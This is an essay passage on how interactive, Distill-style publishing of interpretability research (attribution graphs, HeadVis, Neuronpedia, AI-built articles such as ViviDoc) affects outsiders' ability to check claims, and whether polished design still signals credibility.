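Other gaps are harder to see. Readers see only the prompts on which the method worked. Ameisen and colleagues' graphs can show that information moved from one word to another without explaining why the model attended to the earlier word. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the method to explain this. The graphs are also hard to read when a feature acts to prevent an answer.

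Lindsey and colleagues partly make up for these weaknesses by running their intervention tests on the original model. They replaced the "Texas" features with features for California and other places. Features for Georgia made the model answer "Atlanta", and features for the Byzantine Empire made it answer "Constantinople". Such a series of answers would be hard to get if the "Texas" box meant something else entirely.

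But the researchers chose the replacements and the strength of each intervention. A skeptical reader might want to try 50 more places, or suppress an equally strong set of unrelated features to see whether that also disrupts the answer. Readers can't run either test by exploring the published graph, and nobody outside Anthropic can run them on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Trying the method on a known mechanism

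Outsiders can try the method on other models. In May 2025 Anthropic released *circuit-tracer*, a library for making attribution graphs of popular open models, along with a website for exploring them (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Users can also run intervention tests with the library by setting features to chosen values and recording how the model's output changes.

Goodfire's replication used GPT-2 Small, an old and fairly simple language model, and a task that Hanna and colleagues had analyzed in 2023. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 11. Hanna's team had found neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones. Goodfire trained its own replacement features, wrote its own version of the graph algorithm, and published the graph without grouping the features by hand.

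To see what the influential features did, the company varied the starting year across about 100 prompts. For each feature, it drew a grid showing which answers were promoted at each starting year. A true greater-than feature should produce a diagonal boundary, because the cutoff should rise with the starting year.

Several features favored larger numbers, but not always in the right way. The feature that most influenced the answer "18" promoted years above 12, especially those above 60, almost regardless of the starting year. It would push the model toward 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Yet the passages that most activated it suggested that it was comparing dates. Another feature contributed only when the starting year was 11, which looks more like a memorized case than a comparison. A third favored small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

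Goodfire also found a feature that promoted even numbers after odd starting years. In its top examples, the feature activated just before the second half of contrasting pairs, such as "pros and cons" or "right or wrong". Goodfire suggests that it represents opposition in general. That idea is appealing but needs further tests, and Goodfire picked the feature by hand as one of the clearer or more interesting ones.

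Goodfire concluded that the method finds relevant structure, though the result was less clean than the earlier account. It couldn't explain why the grids and top examples disagreed. A flaw in the method may not be the cause, because the grids measure each feature in isolation and the company had chosen all the features using the single prompt about 1711. An independent account and a second kind of display made the disagreement visible. A reader who had seen only the top examples would probably have accepted the greater-than label.

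This check gives limited support to Anthropic's findings about Claude. It suggests that the method can find real structure but that its labels can be too neat, and it can't show which labels in "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" have this problem.

### Guess first, then hover

Recent tools from the same team make checking easier in some respects. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built *HeadVis*, a display for attention heads. When a reader hovers over a word, the display highlights the earlier words the head attends to. In one example, they suggest that readers guess where the head will attend before hovering. This is a good use of interactivity because a reader who has committed to a guess can find out that it was wrong.

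One of their case studies shows that even a good display of saved data can miss part of a model's behavior. An attention head they had studied for its role in line breaks also handled years, which the model reads in two pieces, such as "1" and "776". The saved examples and feature attributions were consistent with a simple rule covering every year from 1000 to 1999. When the team tried the years one by one, they found that the head attended strongly only up to 1986, a cutoff that neither the examples nor the attributions had revealed.

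In another case, the team found an explanation by typing new sentences. They noticed that an attention head seemed to attend to whatever did not belong with a place, so they wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, though one was elsewhere. At the country's name, the head attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others 98% of the time. The pattern was much messier in ordinary text, and Luger and colleagues say they understand only part of what this head does.

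Readers can't type new sentences into the open release. A hosted demonstration covers some of Claude 3.5 Haiku's attention heads, with saved attributions for a few examples. Outsiders can connect the released interface to their own models, but they have to build the supporting software. Anthropic's code repository, *headvis*, also comes with a warning that nobody maintains it.

Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, has filled some of the gap. In *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced displays for more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models. The site also runs over 20 models live and lets visitors intervene on them. A reader who doubts the story about foreign cities could therefore look for a similar head in an open model and experiment on that model, but could not experiment on the head that Anthropic described.

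### Do readers use the controls?

These options help little if nobody uses them. In *Communicating with Interactive Articles* (Distill, 2020), Fred Hohman and colleagues drew on research in education, journalism and visualization to argue for interactive writing. They argued that people can learn by playing with a system, predicting an answer before seeing it, and choosing their own path through the material.

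Those are plausible benefits, but they concern learning what an author wants to teach. A well-made figure might also help a reader learn a mistaken explanation. To find out whether a feature browser helps people judge a label, researchers would have to ask its users to predict which new passages will activate the feature, then compare their accuracy with that of people who saw the same examples on a static page. Nobody seems to have published such a test or reported how many Thread readers open a feature's random sample.

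Few readers are likely to check, since Lindsey and colleagues' graph tool takes time to learn and Goodfire's interactive graph doesn't work on phones.

Access is still valuable if most readers check nothing. Suppose 20,000 people read an article, one in a thousand examines the data carefully, and each of those 20 has a 10% chance of noticing a particular mistake. If they work independently, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The commenter on Casper's review who checked a feature from "Scaling Monosemanticity" did this kind of checking on behalf of other readers.

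But someone who opens the original article today has no obvious way of knowing that comment exists.

### Keeping the results of checks

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) propose a remedy for this in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*. They begin with two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same neural network mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their methods made the results impossible to compare directly. Peer review of each paper separately had not revealed the conflict.

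They want a shared platform where researchers can post replications, failed attempts, criticisms and small extensions at any time, including results too minor for a paper. Useful habits from those discussions would gradually become guidelines. A second system would record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. For example, if someone showed that a feature labeled "Texas" responded to something else, the system could flag every attribution graph that relied on the label.

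Lan and colleagues' early guidelines closely match the problems in this section. Under these guidelines, auditors should check whether researchers used random samples as well as chosen examples, ran the method on a random baseline, tried inputs designed to break the explanation, and intervened on the model. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist could create a false sense of rigor. Readers might trust a badge for passing an audit as uncritically as they trust good typography.

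Participation may be the harder problem. The space for outside comments on the Thread's first paper contains only entries by Olah. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their platform would be much less useful without an active community. Some of the checks they recommend also require access to the model. Volunteers can run a random baseline on GPT-2 in an afternoon, but they would have to ask Anthropic to run one on Claude.

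## Does polish still set well-funded teams apart?

Outsiders can now make an article look like one of Anthropic's without help from its designers. Free templates and public websites supply the layout and many of the interactive displays, and AI systems can write much of the remaining code. However, outsiders still need Anthropic's permission to experiment on Claude.

### Free templates and shared tools

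Distill's template handles typography, citations and footnotes, but not diagrams. Distill's guide recommends making still diagrams in a drawing program and moving ones with D3.js, a programming library. Newer templates based on Distill need less setup. The one in Posit's *(Re-)introducing Distill for R Markdown* requires only the statistical language R and one add-on package.

In *Bringing paper to life* (2025), the AI company Hugging Face presents a template that it describes as a direct continuation of Distill. Authors write in Markdown, a simple text format, and the template adds citations, margin notes, matching color palettes and a PDF copy. Hugging Face promises "No web knowledge required", but the setup instructions use several command-line tools, and custom interactive figures still require code. The template has a field for a DOI but none for reviewers' names.

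Researchers were trying to reduce the work of making interactive articles before AI could write them. *Fidyll* (Conlen and Heer, 2022) describes a tool that turns one source file into an interactive article, slides, a video and a PDF. Authors had to write 80–90% less markup around their text than with an earlier tool, but they still had to supply the graphics. A machine-learning researcher, one of seven people interviewed for the paper, said of choosing colors and arranging elements, "It's work that is not even seen."

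Attribution graphs have become much easier to produce. Johnny Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, reported that users of Neuronpedia, the site Lin founded, had made almost 5,000 of them about two weeks after Anthropic released its library. A user types a prompt and gets a shareable graph within seconds. The site could then generate graphs only for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, but researchers using other models could upload their own graphs in a format based on Anthropic's.

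These are the tangled working graphs, so someone still has to group the features, draw the tidy version and run the intervention tests. Someone also has to check the automatic labels. The site's older labeling method labeled one feature "citation numbers" when it was active just before the number 8. A newer method gave the correct label, "say 8", but Lin warned that this method might miss patterns across longer passages.

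An outsider's graph also depends on work that companies have already paid for. Anthropic's fellows program built the library, and the Gemma graphs use replacement features that Google DeepMind had trained. To study a model without such features, a researcher must first find the computing power to train them.

Feature pages have also spread beyond the large labs. According to *Announcing Neuronpedia*, Anthropic published displays for its own features, Callum McDougall reproduced them as free software, and Neuronpedia used that software to host features from other researchers. Authors can now link to a feature's page or embed it in an article. In October 2026, Neuronpedia listed releases by Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as by individuals such as David Chanin and Andy Arditi.

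On that site, readers can tell almost nothing about an author's budget from the look of a feature page. But of the nine releases the site marked as featured, five came from Anthropic or its fellows program and two from Google DeepMind. The featured releases may well be the most useful to visitors, but they also get the most attention.

### Articles that AI can write

AI can now do some of the work that templates leave to the author. *Human-Agent Collaborative Paper-to-Page Crafting* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents AutoPage, which turns a finished paper into a web page in under 15 minutes for less than ten cents. Distill told its authors to expect more than 100 hours, but for a very different product. AutoPage reuses the paper's figures, and its interactivity consists of features such as navigation bars and collapsible sections.

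AutoPage's automatic checkers compare the page with the paper, so they can catch claims that the AI invented but not errors that were already in the paper.

Tang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *ViviDoc*, aimed for something closer to a Distill article. Their system divides the work between a person and several AI agents:

1. The person enters a topic, and a planning agent breaks it into short units, each with a plan for the text and an interactive figure.
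2. The person can edit, reorder or delete units before any code exists.
3. A styling agent offers choices, such as how technical the writing should be, and the person picks.
4. Another agent writes the text and then the code for each figure, and an evaluating agent checks that the code is valid and that no unit is missing.
5. The person asks for changes by chat.

Each figure's plan lists the variables, what appears on screen, what the reader can change, and the fact the reader should discover. In one example, a slider sets a circle's radius *r* between 0.5 and 5. The program calculates the circumference as 2π*r* and the diameter as 2*r*, and the reader sees that their ratio is about 3.14159 at every setting.

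This is a reasonable way to teach a known fact, but the figure provides no evidence for it. The *r* cancels, so the program displays whatever value of π its author gave it. If the code used 3.2, the slider would show a constant ratio of 3.2 just as smoothly. An interpretability figure built this way could respond to every click without using any data from the model. Authors can avoid this by connecting the figure to their saved results, but they have to know to ask for it.

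Tang and colleagues tested ViviDoc against three general-purpose AI agent systems. Twelve people rated 36 documents on nine topics without knowing which system had made each one. *Demonstrating ViviDoc* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier test in which three experts compared 20 documents from ViviDoc and from a single prompt to the same model. All ratings are out of 5.

| Test | Quality rated | ViviDoc | Comparison |
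|---|---|---|---|
| 12 raters, against the best rival system | Content | 4.43 | 2.79 |
| 12 raters, against the best rival system | Interaction design | 4.33 | 3.55 |
| 3 experts, against a single prompt | Content | 4.17 | 2.07 |
| 3 experts, against a single prompt | Interaction | 4.00 | 2.40 |
| 3 experts, against a single prompt | Visual quality | 3.73 | 2.37 |

The researchers switched off human editing for both tests, so these scores show what the agents could do alone. Stronger models released since then would probably score higher. In a separate study, 12 people each used the full system to make two documents and rated the results 4.58 on average.

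The benchmark took its topics from 101 existing interactive documents, including some from Distill, but nobody rated the originals alongside ViviDoc's versions, and nobody rated factual accuracy. Some participants wanted the system to look up recent research papers, which suggests that it works better for settled topics than for new findings. *I-WebGenBench* (2026) sets a task closer to scientific publishing, with 201 descriptions of interactive applications based on research papers. But the AI works only from the description, so an application could show the behavior a paper describes whether or not the paper's data support it.

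AI systems that grade these pages can also reward visual quality over interactivity and teaching value. For *Evaluating Interactivity*, Wang, Wang and Wen (2026) collected 2,497 AI-generated interactive explanations and had people rate some of them. In a sample the paper labels "biased", an AI judge's scores had a correlation of 0.67 with people's ratings of visual quality, but about zero with their ratings of interactivity and teaching value. In a balanced sample, the judge's scores tracked all three fairly well. Developers who rely on such a judge could end up with pages that look better without explaining more.

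### What still takes time and money

Even small decorations take effort. In *Review and Analysis of Scientific Paper Embellishments*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 1,470 visualization papers for extras such as colored terms and tiny icons in the text. The share of papers using them rose from about 18% in 2019 to about 41% in 2024, and they suggest that easier tools may be one reason. They also decorated their own paper, and found it time-consuming to decide what to add, design it and find the right code. AI helped with the code, but only when they gave it very specific instructions.

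Scientists outside computing face more basic obstacles. For *Here Be Sharks!* (2026), Berger, Pollock and colleagues held a workshop with seven marine biologists and later showed a prototype to three of them. The biologists wanted interactive figures but often lacked the programming skills to make them, and their journals publish static pages. One couldn't get an interactive plot into PowerPoint and gave up on showing it in class. Another valued interactivity partly because it "generates this buzz", which leads people to read and cite a paper.

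Interpretability researchers already write code and can publish on their own websites, so these obstacles should matter less to them. They have more in common with the biologist who plotted only the 200 most common groups of bacteria in a sample and worried about leaving out rare but important ones. AI can quickly draw the plot with or without the rare groups, but someone who understands the data has to decide which is fair.

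Suppose an article takes 100 hours of design and 100 hours of experiments and checking. If AI cuts the design to 10 hours, the total falls from 200 hours to 110, and experiments and checking make up 91% of the remaining time. An independent researcher saves a lot of time, but a large team still has more people to run controls and read drafts. It may also be able to test a commercial model that nobody else can.

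When AI writes a figure's code, the authors need to do some extra work to check its output against the original results, because a software error like the one in the Thread's first paper may not be visible in the finished diagram.

Some of the checking is also becoming easier. Neuronpedia's 2026 list of community projects includes early versions of Zach Goldfine's software for replicating interpretability papers and Davide Zani's tool for running standard analyses with one line of code. Researchers can use such tools to repeat known tests quickly, but they still have to think of tests that could show their own claims are wrong.

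The same list includes Michael J. Kenney's *Circuit-Motifs*, which looks for recurring patterns of connections in attribution graphs. Independent researchers are building on the shared tools, but long independent articles from 2025 or 2026 in the full Distill style are hard to find. Goodfire's replication comes close, but Goodfire is a company. Outsiders may still find the style too laborious, or they may be taking Ameisen's advice to skip it. Nobody seems to have studied how readers received independent work in this style.

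### What cheap polish tells readers

When polish takes almost no time or money, authors have little reason to save it for their sound results. It should then be weaker evidence of an author's resources and of the care that went into the work.

In the earlier invented example, half of all results were sound, the well-funded team polished 170 of its 200 results, and the independents polished six of theirs. Suppose AI now lets the independents polish 100, 55 sound and 45 unsound, while the team still polishes 170. The team's share of all polished articles then drops from 97% to 63%.

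The chance that a randomly chosen polished article is sound stays at about 54%, because polish was already a weak sign of soundness. But the chance that a polished article by an independent is sound falls from 83% to 55%, so a reader who still uses the old figure will trust these articles far too much. Once readers adjust, independents who publish plain articles also lose a little credibility, because the chance that their results are sound falls from 49% to 45%.

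Good writing may already be losing its value as a signal in this way. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied job applications on Freelancer.com. An employer may receive about 60 applications within minutes, according to Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* Employers could once treat a well-written, tailored application as a sign of ability, but now that anyone can use AI to send one, it should be a much weaker sign.

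The best evidence that readers adjust also comes from hiring. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports field experiments in which AI improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants. The better letters didn't lead to more interviews, because AI mostly improved standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they placed more value on high-quality letters that people had written themselves.

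The recruiters adjusted after someone told them about the AI, but readers of a web article often can't tell how its authors made it. If readers start to prefer visibly handmade work, teams with professional designers could regain some of their advantage.

Readers who are slow to adjust, and still take sophisticated prose as a good sign, may be drawn to weaker scientific papers. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analyzed 2.1 million preprints and found that AI use had reversed the relationship between complex writing and quality. Scientists who adopted AI also produced 24% to 89% more papers, depending on field and background. With more papers to get through, readers may be more tempted to judge by appearance.

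STOC 2027, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now requires a video of an author explaining each submission. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its program committee says this is because AI has made it much easier to write papers without understanding them.

There is no comparable evidence that interpretability readers have begun to discount polished design. At least one prominent reader, the software developer and AI blogger Simon Willison (2025), was delighted that two Anthropic papers were "glorious mobile friendly HTML pages" instead of PDFs. He was praising the format, and his praise doesn't show that it made the findings more believable.

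Readers who stop relying on design to judge credibility may pay more attention to the evidence, or they may rely more on the author's name. If they rely on names, polish could stop helping little-known researchers just as they become able to afford it.
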